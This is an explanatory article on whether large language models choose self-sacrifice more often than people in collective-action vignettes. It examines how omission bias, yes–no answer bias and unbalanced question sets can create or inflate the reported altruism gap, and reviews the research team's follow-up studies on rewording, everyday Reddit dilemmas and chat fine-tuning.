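# Do Language Models Choose Self-Sacrifice More Often Than People in Collective-Action Dilemmas, or Does the Question's Format Create the Gap?

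## What collective-action vignettes measure and how the question can distort the answer

A vignette is a short written scenario that ends in a question about what someone should do or would do. Psychologists have long used vignettes to study moral judgment because they can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a 404 Media article, retells one for general readers in which your job makes you miserable but many people are better off because you do it, and you are asked whether you would quit.

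Staying would be worse for you but better for everyone else, which makes it the altruistic option. When many people face the same choice, they are in a collective action problem, where each person gains by not contributing even though all would be better off if everyone contributed. A drought is a clearer example than the job. One household's long showers make no visible difference to the reservoir, but if every household reasons that way, the town runs out of water.

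Researchers apply the label "collective action" fairly loosely. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) includes examples such as saving water in a drought, but also donating to people in greater need and helping a competitor. A donor may get nothing back even if everybody donates, so some of these stories are closer to generosity than to the textbook collective-action problem.

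Researchers now give the same vignettes to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave vignettes to both models and people, and the models picked the altruistic option more often. The altruism gap is the rate at which models pick the altruistic option minus the rate at which people do on the same vignettes.

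A positive gap could mean that models lean towards self-sacrifice, or it could be a response-format artifact, caused by how researchers collect the answers and not by what the respondent favours. Telling these apart takes care, because the answer to a yes/no question about a dilemma reflects several things at once.

Even a perfectly neutral question would not isolate generosity. Vignettes measure only stated choices, since nobody who answers one loses a job or goes thirsty. The answers also depend on beliefs about how much one person's action matters. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (2024) reports that people underestimate what one individual can do about a collective problem, and that joint action often seems worthwhile to them when individual action does not, even at the same expected ratio of costs to benefits. A person who takes the long shower may care about the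 town but think that one shower is irrelevant. A model that picks the short shower may put more weight on the town, or may only believe that a single contribution matters more. The altruism rate does not separate concern for the town from beliefs about one person's effect.

### The pull towards doing nothing

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing over acting, regardless of the outcome. In the classic human study, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to face a much stronger opponent. John knows that the opponent is allergic to the cayenne pepper in the house salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another the opponent orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet. In both, John wants his opponent to get a stomach ache. Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) rated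 his silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated a silent ending as worse. The figure was similar (68%) for a story about a witness who either lies to the police or lets an innocent driver take the blame.

Those students were judging somebody else's conduct, whereas respondents to a collective-action vignette make a choice. Another experiment by Spranca and colleagues comes closer to that. They asked 48 people to imagine an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a procedure that would prevent it but carried a 15% chance of the same damage. Each person rated both options from the standpoint of a physician, a patient and a public health official. The researchers then swapped the two risks. Across all the versions, people rated doing nothing 16 points above treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. They rarely preferred the riskier option, but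 did so more often when it was doing nothing (19 of 144 comparisons, or 13%) than when it was treatment (3 of 144, or 2%).

Later work is also consistent with a real but moderate effect. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an overall effect of g = 0.45, so ratings of harmful acts and harmful omissions differed by a little under half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and some checks showed signs of publication bias. The effect was also weaker for decisions, which are the concern here, than for judgments of morality and blame.

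Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged an act more harshly than an omission when both led to the worse outcome, but that this difference shrank or reversed when both led to the better outcome. If this is right, people's tendency towards inaction may be weaker when the act helps someone.

Omission bias raises the altruism rate on vignettes where the generous outcome is the default and lowers it where generosity requires an act. In the job story, doing nothing means staying, which is the generous choice, so a respondent who simply prefers to leave things alone will look altruistic. The same respondent will look selfish when asked about a donation, because doing nothing means keeping the money. Whether a set of vignettes overstates or understates altruism therefore depends on how many there are of each kind.

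Some philosophers hold that the difference between doing and allowing matters morally in itself. If they are right, "bias" is the wrong word for a preference for inaction, but the preference distorts an altruism rate by the same amount whether it is principled or careless.

### The pull of the answer word

Yes–no bias is a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no", whichever choice the word stands for. Survey researchers have known about a related bias, acquiescence, for decades. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, quotes the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick's definition, "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and his estimate that the effect is around 10%. One common explanation is politeness, since disagreeing with a questionnaire can feel like contradicting someone in authority.

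Braun looked for the same tendency in five language models, mostly using questions about legal texts. In English, the models instead leaned towards answering "no", even when "no" signalled agreement.

The job vignette isolates the effect of the answer word. "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" are about the same job, the same people and the same two courses of action, but the generous answer is "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Staying is the do-nothing option under either wording, because you remain employed unless you resign. A respondent with a pure omission bias would therefore stay both times. 404 Media's article mistakes the change in wording for a switch between acting and not acting.

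A respondent who leans towards "no" stays when asked "Do you quit?" and leaves when asked "Do you stay?". Asking both questions can therefore help distinguish this tendency from a preference for staying or leaving.

The distortion is larger when models are compared with people, because people's bias, where they have one, is towards "yes" rather than "no". When the question is "Do you quit?", an acquiescent person is more likely to choose quitting and a "no"-leaning model is more likely to choose staying, so both biases widen the altruism gap. Asking "Do you stay?" instead makes both biases narrow the gap, and could eliminate or reverse it.

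### Crossing the default with the answer word

To separate the two pulls, researchers need to vary the default outcome (what happens if the chooser does nothing) and the answer word independently. Rewording the question takes care of the answer word. Varying the default means changing the story. Suppose that your contract in the hated job runs out on Friday unless you sign a renewal. Now staying takes an act and leaving takes none. That gives four versions of one vignette:

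| | You stay unless you resign | You leave unless you renew |
|---|---|---|
| "No" is the altruistic answer | "Do you quit?" | "Do you let the contract run out?" |
| "Yes" is the altruistic answer | "Do you stay?" | "Do you renew?" |

A committed altruist stays in all four cells. Someone who always prefers doing nothing stays in the left column and leaves in the right one. Someone who always answers "no" stays in the top row and leaves in the bottom row. The last two respondents both have an altruism rate of 50% over the whole table, which is the right score because their answers have nothing to do with altruism.

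Real respondents combine several tendencies, which the table can separate. In an invented example, a model chooses to stay 85% of the time for "Do you quit?", 55% for "Do you stay?", 65% for "Do you let the contract run out?" and 35% for "Do you renew?", for an average of 60%. The rate of staying averages 70% in the left column and 50% in the right, so the default shifts it by 20 points. The rate averages 75% in the top row and 45% in the bottom, so the answer word shifts it by 30 points.

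Everyday questions tend to fall on one diagonal of this table because people ask about the act, as in "Do you quit?" or "Do you donate?" Answering "no" to these questions always means doing nothing, so the two pulls always point the same way. With the invented numbers, a researcher who asked only "Do you quit?" and "Do you renew?" would see 85% and 35%. That 50-point drop is the sum of both effects, and more data from those two cells would not separate them.

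Trolley dilemmas in moral psychology have a version of this problem. They usually ask whether to pull a lever that kills one person and saves several, and saving the larger number always requires acting. A refusal to pull the lever may therefore come from a rule against killing or from a dislike of intervening, and *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* notes that trolley-type scenarios alone cannot separate the two. One remedy is the CNI model, which separately estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and general preference for inaction. A simpler remedy is to write a second version of each story in which doing nothing leads to the outcome that previously required an act, as in the experiment in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*.

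In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron had earlier used the same idea to test whether people prefer inaction itself or just the status quo, which inaction usually preserves. In their scenarios, things would change unless someone acted, and people still preferred inaction.

Changing the default does more than reword the question. Signing a renewal is a new commitment in a way that failing to resign is not, so a sensible person could decline to renew but also choose not to resign. A shift between the columns of the table may therefore reflect a substantive view about commitments. It is much harder to justify making a different choice when the question changes from "Do you quit?" to "Do you stay?".

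### How an unbalanced set of questions creates altruism

Here is an invented respondent with no moral views at all, who answers "no" 90% of the time whatever the question. Give this respondent nine vignettes. In six of them "no" happens to be the altruistic answer, and in the other three it is "yes". The respondent picks the altruistic option 90% of the time on the six and 10% of the time on the three, so the altruism rate is

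(6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 9 = 5.7 / 9 ≈ 63%.

If people choose the altruistic option half the time on these nine vignettes, the altruism gap is 13 points, all of it due to the answer format. If "no" were the altruistic answer in only three of the nine, the same respondent would score 37% and look selfish. On a balanced set, the respondent would score 50%.

If "no" is the altruistic answer in a share f of the vignettes and the respondent answers "no" with probability q, the score is ½ + (2f − 1)(q − ½). The distortion is the product of an imbalance in the questions and an imbalance in the respondent. Removing either imbalance eliminates the distortion, but researchers control only the questions. The formula also applies to omission bias, with f as the share of vignettes in which doing nothing is generous and q as the probability of choosing to do nothing.

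### Reading a mirrored pair

The most direct way to balance a set is to ask every question in two versions, called a mirrored pair. A respondent who favours the same outcome in both versions must answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, as with "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" Such a respondent is frame-consistent.

Each pair of answers falls into one of four classes. Let A be the share of pairs with two altruistic answers, S the share with two selfish answers, N the share with two "no"s and Y the share with two "yes"es, so that A + S + N + Y = 1. On "Do you quit?" the altruistic answer is "no", which turns up in the A pairs and the N pairs. On "Do you stay?" it is "yes", which turns up in the A pairs and the Y pairs. So:

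- altruism rate on "Do you quit?" = A + N
- altruism rate on "Do you stay?" = A + Y

The two rates add up to 2A + N + Y, which equals 1 + A − S because N + Y = 1 − A − S. Half of this sum is the average altruism rate, ½ + (A − S)/2, where A is the share of pairs with two altruistic answers and S is the share with two selfish ones. Subtracting one rate from the other gives N − Y, the share of no–no pairs minus the share of yes–yes pairs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) applies the same algebra to moral dilemmas. It uses the sum of the two rates minus one to estimate the respondent's position, and the difference between the rates to estimate the effect of the wording.

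Suppose a model stays in the job 95% of the time when asked "Do you quit?" and 65% of the time when asked "Do you stay?". The average is 80%, the surplus of consistently altruistic pairs over consistently selfish ones is 60 points, and the wording effect is 30 points. If people choose to stay half the time under either wording, a researcher would report an altruism gap of 45 points after asking only about quitting, or 15 points after asking only about staying. Averaging the two wordings gives a gap of 30 points. In this example the format changes the size of the gap considerably but does not create it. The opposite is true of the invented naysayer, whose rates of 90% and 10% give an average of 50%, a surplus of zero and a wording effect of 80 points.

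The wording effect is a net figure, so random answers tend to cancel out. A respondent who is undecided and answers at random will produce many inconsistent pairs, but about as many yes–yes pairs as no–no pairs. For the same reason, the two rates alone do not show how consistent a respondent is. Rates of 50% under both wordings could come from a respondent who is consistently generous in half the stories and consistently selfish in the other half, or from one who contradicts itself every time, answering "yes" to both wordings in half the stories and "no" to both in the rest. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to match the two answers to each story. This is easy with a model, which can answer each wording in a fresh session with no memory of the other. If each human participant sees only one wording, researchers have two group averages and no pairs to count.

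What a no–no pair means also depends on how the researchers wrote the mirrored question. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if you ask, and the question is whether you have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you stop the friend. The paper classes two "no"s as omission bias, two "yes"es as action bias and the two mixed pairs as frame-consistent. But "no" means doing nothing in both versions, so this pair sits on the diagonal of the table above, and a respondent who merely likes the word "no" gets the same classification as one who dislikes intervening. When the two questions are about quitting and staying, two "no"s cannot come from omission bias, because the second "no" means resigning.

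The design does not remove every effect of the format either. Huang points out that a question ending in "answer yes or no" also prints one option before the other, so a bias towards the first or last option can look like a bias towards a particular word. Swapping the printed order as well fixes this but doubles the number of questions.

Answering "no" to both questions is sometimes reasonable. For example, someone who would ask to go part-time would neither quit nor fully stay.

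## Nine collective action problems put to four models and 285 Americans

Cheung and colleagues reported the altruism gap in the first of four studies in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025. They gave 22 vignettes to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. According to Dolan, each person and model received all 22.

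Nine of the vignettes were collective action problems, and the other 13 were moral dilemmas in which the choice with the better overall results conflicts with a moral rule. The models were more altruistic than the people in the collective action problems and more inclined to endorse doing nothing in the moral dilemmas. Doing nothing was also the altruistic choice in some of the collective action problems, so the models' tendency to endorse inaction could explain some of their altruism.

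### What the respondents read

Press accounts describe only four of the nine stories: saving water in a drought, donating to people in greater need, helping a competitor, and 404 Media's story about the hated job.

Donating and helping a competitor normally require action, while staying in a job does not. Saving water in a drought could go either way, since a household can save water by not watering its lawn or by fitting a new shower head. Sorting the nine stories by whether altruism requires action therefore depends on how each story describes the starting point.

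Huang, who reused the moral dilemmas, traces them to a set that the psychologists Anita Körner and Roland Deutsch based on historical events, with titles such as "Lifeboat", "Ransom" and "Tyrannicide". He gives no source for the nine collective action problems because he did not use them, and the press accounts give none either. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, calls these problems "social dilemmas" in its abstract, which is arguably a better name because it also covers a one-off donation.

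The team used two kinds of prompt. An emulation prompt asks the model to answer as a study participant would, and an advice prompt asks it to advise the person in the dilemma. If about half of people choose the altruistic option, a model that emulates them well should also choose it about half the time, and a much higher rate means it has misjudged them. That standard doesn't apply to advice. Somebody who would quit the miserable job might still tell a friend to stay, so a model's advice could differ from people's own choices even if the model and the people agreed about everything.

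Neither the published abstract nor the press coverage splits the altruism rates by prompt. They also omit the exact wording of the prompts, the number of answers collected from each model, and the statistical model the team fitted. Dolan reports that the patterns held across prompting methods, but that passage is about the biases towards inaction and towards "no", not about altruism.

### The gap appears only where altruism is the default

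The abstract reports only that the models were "more altruistic than participants". The figures come from 404 Media:

| | Altruism takes an act | Altruism means doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People | about half | about half |
| Four models, averaged | about half | 99.25% |

If these figures are right, the models did not differ noticeably from people when generosity required action, and the gap of nearly 50 points appears only in the right-hand column.

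404 Media's example for these figures is probably wrong, because it treats the two wordings of the job question as if they changed the default. Taken literally, it would mean that the models answered "yes" to "Do you stay?" 99% of the time and "no" to "Do you quit?" only half the time. That would be a strong lean towards "yes", whereas the paper's other studies found a lean towards "no". The general statement about acting and not acting is much more likely to reflect the data.

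Dolan's article is harder to reconcile with the table. It lists donating money and helping a competitor as altruistic responses that the models endorsed more often than people did, and both sound like acts. Dolan may have meant them only as examples of altruistic options, not as stories where the gap appeared. The stories may instead have made generosity the default, for example by describing a donation that goes out unless the chooser cancels it. Or the models may have chosen the altruistic option more often than people in those two stories and less often in others that required an act, which would still average out to about half.

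The overall altruism gap depends heavily on how many of the nine stories fall in each column. If the gap is zero in the left column and 49.25 points in the right, the overall gap is 49.25 × k/9, where k is the number of stories in which doing nothing is altruistic. The same models and people could produce a gap of 16 points with k = 3 or 33 points with k = 6. Neither the abstract nor the press accounts give k.

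### Whether inaction alone could produce these rates

The left column is the better test of whether the models are altruistic, because altruism requires acting there and omission bias works against it. A respondent who is as generous as the average participant but strongly prefers doing nothing should score well above half when altruism is the default and well below half when it requires acting. If that preference were strong enough to produce 99% in one column, and equally strong in the other, the other figure would be about 1%.

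The models scored about half, so something seems to have pushed them towards the altruistic option in the left column, roughly enough to cancel their preference for inaction. This is the best evidence in Study 1 that omission bias alone does not explain the gap.

The size of the models' extra altruism depends on how it is calculated. The simplest method takes the midpoint of the two columns, about 75%, as the rate without any influence from the default. That is 25 points above people, and the default adds or subtracts another 25. But percentages have little room to move near 100, so statisticians often use odds instead. A rate of 99.25% is odds of 132 to 1, and 50% is 1 to 1. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 11.5 to 1, or 92%, which would put the models 42 points above people.

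Both calculations assume that the stories in the two columns would appeal equally to the models if the defaults were the same. The human data offer some support, because people chose altruism about equally often in both columns. But models may respond differently than people. The case for keeping a useful job could sway a model more than the case for helping a competitor, regardless of which one requires action. To rule this out, researchers would need to test each story in two versions with opposite defaults.

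The nine collective action problems probably each came with only one default, though the evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues describe the research team's omission-bias test as based on 13 paired vignettes, which is also the number of moral dilemmas in Study 1. Huang's list of source stories includes 13 in an "original/action" version and six of those in an "omission" version as well, and all 13 are moral dilemmas.

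### Whether a lean towards "no" could produce them

The published descriptions suggest that the team did not vary the answer word in the nine stories either. The abstract introduces the bias towards "no" with Study 2, and only for moral dilemmas. Dolan's article mentions it while describing the first study, but that passage is also about moral dilemmas. This evidence is not conclusive, but there is no reported altruism rate for "Do you stay?" to compare with one for "Do you quit?", which a test of the answer word would need.

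If the questions all asked about the act, as everyday questions do, "no" would always mean doing nothing. A respondent who always said "no" would then score 100% in the right column of the results table and 0% in the left. The models' rate of about 50% in the left column rules out such a respondent, just as it rules out pure omission bias.

It does not rule out a model that combines real altruism with a lean towards "no", which would answer such questions just as an altruist with a preference for inaction would. Here are the altruism rates that each would give on the job and donation stories, along with a respondent who just says "no" nearly all the time:

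| | "Do you quit?" | "Do you donate?" | "Do you stay?" | "Do you keep the money?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist who prefers doing nothing | 99% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Altruist who leans towards "no" | 99% | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Near-constant "no" | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

Only the last two questions distinguish the altruists from each other. The first two alone would not show whether the models' 49-point drop came from the default, the answer word or both.

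This matters less for the size of the altruism gap than for its cause, because a bias towards "no" or towards inaction would largely cancel out over an evenly split set of stories. With a split of five to four, the closest nine stories can come to even, either bias could add at most about 6 points to the overall altruism rate of an otherwise undecided respondent, while the results table would give an overall gap of 27 points. With a split of six to three, the bias could add up to 17 points, and the gap would be 33. Format could therefore account for up to about a fifth of the overall gap or about half of it, depending on the number of stories in each column, which would take one line to report.

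### What a rate of 99.25% reveals about the four models

Nobody outside the paper seems to have reported the four models' separate rates, but their average in this column, 99.25%, limits how low any one of them could be. The four rates fall short of 100% by a combined 3 points, so even if one model accounted for the entire shortfall, it would still have chosen the altruistic option 97% of the time.

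By the same reasoning, if five of the stories made altruism the default and each counted equally, none of those five could have an average across the models below 96%, so the models were close to unanimous in each.

The other column has no comparable limits. An average of about half could mean that every model split its answers evenly on every story. It could also mean that two models nearly always chose altruism and two almost never did, or that all four always chose altruism in half the stories and never in the rest. Among people, a rate of one half mostly means that individuals disagree, whereas a model's rate describes how often repeated runs of one system give the same answer. A system can be perfectly consistent on each story and still average 50% across several.

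That difference suggests another way a gap could arise. Suppose a model always chose the option most people prefer. On a story where 55% of people are altruistic, it would be altruistic 100% of the time, and a researcher would report a gap of 45 points. The model would have failed to emulate people by exaggerating a small majority, but the gap wouldn't be a sign of special generosity.

Exaggeration probably does not explain the whole result, though. People's average on the default stories was about half. Unless their rates were almost identical across those stories, most people chose selfishly in some of them, and a model that followed the majority would have scored near zero there. The 99.25% average is too high to include such scores. Exaggeration could still explain the left column, where a mixture of near-certain altruistic and near-certain selfish answers would average out to about half.

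The effect of wording is also hard to see when rates are near 100%. Huang's study of newer models expresses this as p = σ((θ ± m)/s), where p is the probability of choosing an outcome, θ is how strongly the model favours it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The wording adds m in one version of the question and subtracts it in the other, and s is how gradually the model switches between answers.

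Suppose two models both have s = 0.2. One strongly favours staying in the job (θ = 0.9) and is barely affected by the wording (m = 0.08). The other favours staying only moderately (θ = 0.5) and is very sensitive to the wording (m = 0.48). Because θ + m is 0.98 for both, each chooses to stay 99% of the time under the favourable wording, so that score alone can't distinguish them. Under the opposite wording, the first stays 98% of the time and the second 52%.

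### What nine stories can support

With 285 people answering each story, the human rate for a single story has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Recruiting more people would not help much. The main limitation is the number of stories, because the claim that models are more altruistic than people in collective action problems covers a whole class of situations, and the researchers wrote or chose nine of them.

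Repeating the questions does not make up for having so few of them. Huang made 1.35 million model calls on 20 moral dilemmas but still calculated his margins of error by resampling dilemmas, not calls, because many answers to the same few dilemmas are little evidence of how a model would respond to a different one. Lee and colleagues similarly consider the 13 paired vignettes too few for reliable estimates of individual models.

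The problem is worse for the column where altruism takes an act. Suppose that column has four stories and the models' altruism rates vary between them with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is modest if some answers are near-certain. The standard error of the average would then be 12.5 points, and a rough 95% interval around "about half" would run from 25% to 75%. Models could therefore be clearly more altruistic than people even when altruism takes an act, or less altruistic than people. The argument that extra altruism offset the omission bias relies on this column, so it is less secure than the gap itself.

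The default column is less sensitive to the choice of stories because the models' answers hardly varied from one story to the next. If the models were typically undecided about situations like these, near-unanimity in every story would be unlikely unless the selection was unusual. It is unclear from these stories how far the result extends. They were short and, judging by the ones in the press, the benefit to the group was clear. The models might choose self-sacrifice less often if the sacrifice were larger or the benefit to others more doubtful.

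### The authors' explanation

According to Dolan, the researchers caution that the models' altruism may not reflect deep moral reasoning and could instead come from fine-tuning, in which developers train models to avoid harm and be helpful. Study 1 cannot test this directly because all four models had already been through chat fine-tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The paper later compares Llama models with and without that training to look for the source of the biases towards inaction and "no".

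The split between the two columns fits one half of the explanation better than the other. Training for helpfulness should make a model more generous in general, including with money, yet the models donated, helped or otherwise acted for others no more often than people did. It is also unclear whom a helpful model should help. Under an advice prompt, the person asking is the one with the miserable job, and helping that person might well mean telling them to quit.

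Training to avoid harm fits the results better. When altruism is the default, the selfish option leaves other people worse off, because they lose someone who was doing useful work, whereas when altruism requires action, the selfish option leaves them as they were. A model that was reluctant to recommend harming others but had no strong view about helping them would almost always choose altruism in the first kind of story and might be undecided in the second. This is very close to what 404 Media reports.

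On this account, the models distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. The 13 moral dilemmas provide some evidence against this account. According to Dolan, the models favoured inaction in those dilemmas whether or not acting broke a moral rule. For example, when the decision was whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, they tended to recommend keeping things as they were. A reluctance to do harm should have the most effect when acting breaks a rule, so this pattern looks more like a general bias against intervening. The evidence is not decisive, because an act can harm someone without breaking a rule.

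A different drought story would separate the two accounts better. Suppose your garden hose is already running and will drain the shared well overnight unless you walk out and turn it off. Doing nothing would then harm the neighbours. A model that avoids causing harm should turn off the hose, while one that merely prefers inaction should be less likely to. None of the stories the press describes works this way.

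A simpler possibility is that the models have learned what a good answer to an ethics question sounds like. Recommending that someone stay in a job that helps people sounds better than recommending that they quit. This would explain the high altruism rates, but not why the better-sounding answers became less common when they required an act. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, the paper warns that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

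### Newer models

All four models were current in 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The preprint's abstract lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and reports the same finding from a comparison with the same 285 people. If those are earlier versions than the ones in the published paper, the gap persisted through one round of updates. But they may just be family names, since the abstract also mentions GPT-4o. Cheung announced an updated preprint in December 2024 that added the fine-tuning study.

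Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the nine collective action problems on a model from 2025 or 2026. Huang's study comes closest. It tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but used only the moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues built their scenarios from a different collection.

Guessing the result from the moral dilemmas would be risky. Huang found that neither a model's release date nor its size predicted which response-format biases it had, so there is no standard correction to apply to the 2024 figures. A new test would need only 36 prompts to cover nine stories with both defaults and both answer words. Maier, Cheung and Lieder have put their code and data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository.

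## The same research team's tests of rewording, everyday dilemmas and chat training

The answers in Study 1 could have come from a bias toward inaction or a bias toward saying "no". Cheung and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in Studies 2 and 3, which had 474 and 491 participants. They preregistered both studies, committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. In Study 4 they investigated whether the biases come from the way developers train chatbots. Hardly any of this work concerns the altruism gap, so there is less evidence for the gap than for the two biases.

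### Study 2: one dilemma in four versions

For Study 2, the team rewrote the moral dilemmas so that the same choice could appear under different questions and from different starting points. According to Dolan, one of the dilemmas is whether to allow medically assisted suicide, where the existing law could either allow it or ban it. The questions in this table, which treat you as the minister who decides, are illustrations and not the team's own wording.

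| | The law bans it now | The law allows it now |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" changes the law | "Do you legalise it?" | "Do you ban it?" |
| "Yes" leaves the law alone | "Do you keep it illegal?" | "Do you keep it legal?" |

As in the job example, comparing the four answers separates three influences on them: the minister's view of assisted suicide, a preference for leaving the law alone, and a bias towards "yes" or "no".

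Dolan reports that in Study 2 the models still favoured inaction and also leaned towards answering "no", while people's answers stayed fairly stable across versions. The bias towards "no" therefore does not fully explain the models' preference for inaction. The abstract of the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the yes–no bias as an influence of phrasing "even when physical action remains the same".

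The abstracts give the direction of both biases in Study 2 but not their size, and they differ slightly on which models leaned towards "no". The preprint, with 490 participants, reports the lean in every model except GPT-4o, while the published abstract, with 474, reports it in "most" models and names no exception. The two are compatible, since three of four models is most of them. But the exception matters for the later claim about training, because GPT-4o is a chat model like the other three.

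The team probably didn't write all four versions of every story. Huang lists an omission version for only six of the 13 dilemmas. For his 20 items, he could take seven pairs of opposite questions word for word from the team's materials and had to write at least one question for each of the rest. Three versions of a story are enough to estimate the three tendencies if their effects simply add up, but checking that assumption requires a fourth. If only six or seven stories came in several versions, separating the two biases depends on those few. Lee and colleagues, however, count 13 pairs.

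There is better evidence that the lean towards "no" extends beyond 2024 models. Huang put the team's questions, with counterparts in the same style, to three newer models with their reasoning switched off or set to none. The share of pairs answered "no" twice exceeded the share answered "yes" twice by 58 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Those numbers are large, but the two Claude models are not typical, because they already had the largest apparent yes–no biases among the ten models Huang tested. Luna's figure is also uncertain, because its result on an identically worded item moved by 17 points between two rounds of testing.

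In his main experiment, Huang had reworded questions only by replacing "approve" with "oppose". When he paired the team's original questions with versions reworded this way, the surpluses were 48, 83 and 14 points. For the Claude models, he detected no difference between this method and the full rewording, but Luna's surplus more than doubled with the full rewording. A model's measured yes–no bias may therefore depend on how the questions are reworded, even on a fixed set of stories.

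### Study 3: a roommate in trouble

Historical dilemmas about ransoms and tyrants are very different from what people ask chatbots. For Study 3, the team adapted dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. 404 Media mentions the categories "pregnant", "family dog" and "roommate", and opens its article with a roommate dilemma in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One wording asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help.

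A respondent who says "no" to both questions stays on the call the first time and goes to help the second time. Neither omission bias nor selfishness can produce these answers, because either one would lead the respondent to stay on the call both times.

The same article also describes a variant in which the meeting hasn't started and you are sitting next to your roommate while she asks for help. Now helping is what happens if you do nothing. Adding a fourth question completes the set:

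| Where you are | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| On the call | "Do you leave to help?" | You stay on the call |
| On the call | "Do you stay rather than help?" | You go and help |
| With your roommate | "Do you go to the meeting?" | You keep helping |
| With your roommate | "Do you stay with her?" | You join the call |

Someone who always says "no" helps in the two middle rows, and someone who always does nothing helps in the last two. Even with the same concern for the roommate, a model with both biases would look most caring when asked "Do you go to the meeting?", where both biases favour helping, and least caring when asked "Do you leave to help?", where both favour the call.

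#### How large the lean was

404 Media reports that people in this study had an average difference of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", and that the four models' differences ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Its description doesn't make clear whether this difference is how much more often a respondent says "no" than "yes", or how far the respondent's choices shift when the wording flips.

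Those two numbers are equal when the set of mirrored pairs is balanced. A pair with consistent answers has one "no" and one "yes", which cancel out, so both numbers equal the share of no–no pairs minus the share of yes–yes pairs.

On this reading, the most biased model answered "no" to about 67% of the questions, so it must have answered "no" to both questions in at least a third of the pairs. The least biased model answered "no" about 55% of the time, a bias still twice as large as the human one.

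The 9.8 figure also qualifies the preprint's claim that GPT-4o was an exception. If all four figures measure a lean towards "no", as the article implies, GPT-4o also leaned that way in everyday dilemmas and may just have had the smallest lean.

#### Whether two "no"s are a contradiction here

Everyday dilemmas are more realistic, but they may have made the yes–no result harder to interpret. 404 Media describes the two wordings as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA is the forum's abbreviated name. These questions are about blame, and a person can reasonably answer "no" to both. You're not an awful roommate if you leave an important call to help, and you may not be one if you stay on it. But you can't consistently answer "no" to both "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?", because you have to do one or the other.

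If the questions were phrased as they are on the forum, some of the models' "no" answers could come from leniency, a reluctance to tell users that they behaved badly. That would be a substantive attitude rather than an attachment to the word "no". The logic of the questions can explain only so much of the lean toward "no", because people answering the same questions could also have excused both choices and rarely seem to have leaned that way. But models may be more lenient than people. Study 2 doesn't have this problem, at least for dilemmas like the one about assisted suicide, where the minister has to choose a law.

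Dolan reports that the models also had a strong omission bias in Study 3 and that the human participants did not. This is a little surprising because omission bias is a familiar human tendency, though earlier studies found it to be weaker in decisions than in judgments of blame.

#### What the Reddit dilemmas can say about altruism

At least one of the stories sets self-interest against helping somebody, since the roommate needs you and the call matters to you. Others do not, such as a choice Dolan mentions between spending time with a partner and with friends, where the options differ in who benefits and neither is obviously the selfish one.

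Even the roommate story is not a collective action problem, because one person needs help from one other person and the outcome doesn't depend on whether many people act the same way. It is closer to the donation story in Study 1 than to the drought story.

The published results for Study 3 cover the two biases but give no altruism rate. The yes–no bias is large enough that a rate calculated from a single wording could be badly wrong. If the most biased model were undecided between the call and the roommate, and its bias on this story matched its average, it would help 33% of the time when asked whether it leaves and 67% of the time when asked whether it stays. If half of people help under either wording, a researcher using the first wording would report that the model is 17 points more selfish than people, and a researcher using the second would report that it is 17 points more altruistic.

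### Study 4: the same model with different training

All the models in the first three studies had been through chat fine-tuning, so those studies could not show whether it caused the biases. Testing this requires a model from before that training. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release such versions of their models, but Meta has released Llama 3.1 both before and after chat fine-tuning.

The team added a third version called Centaur. Its developers also started from Llama 3.1 but trained it on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, with the aim of predicting what people do in experiments. According to Dolan, the results were:

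| Version | Further training after pretraining | Omission bias | Yes–no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | None | Not found | Not found |
| Chat Llama 3.1 | Conversation as an assistant | Strong | Strong |
| Centaur | Human answers in psychology experiments | Not found | Not found |

If the enormous amount of human writing used in pretraining had taught the model to favour inaction or the word "no", the pretrained version should already have shown these biases. It did not, which counts against the idea that the models simply absorbed human omission bias from text, or learned to answer "no" from a forum full of verdicts about other people's behaviour.

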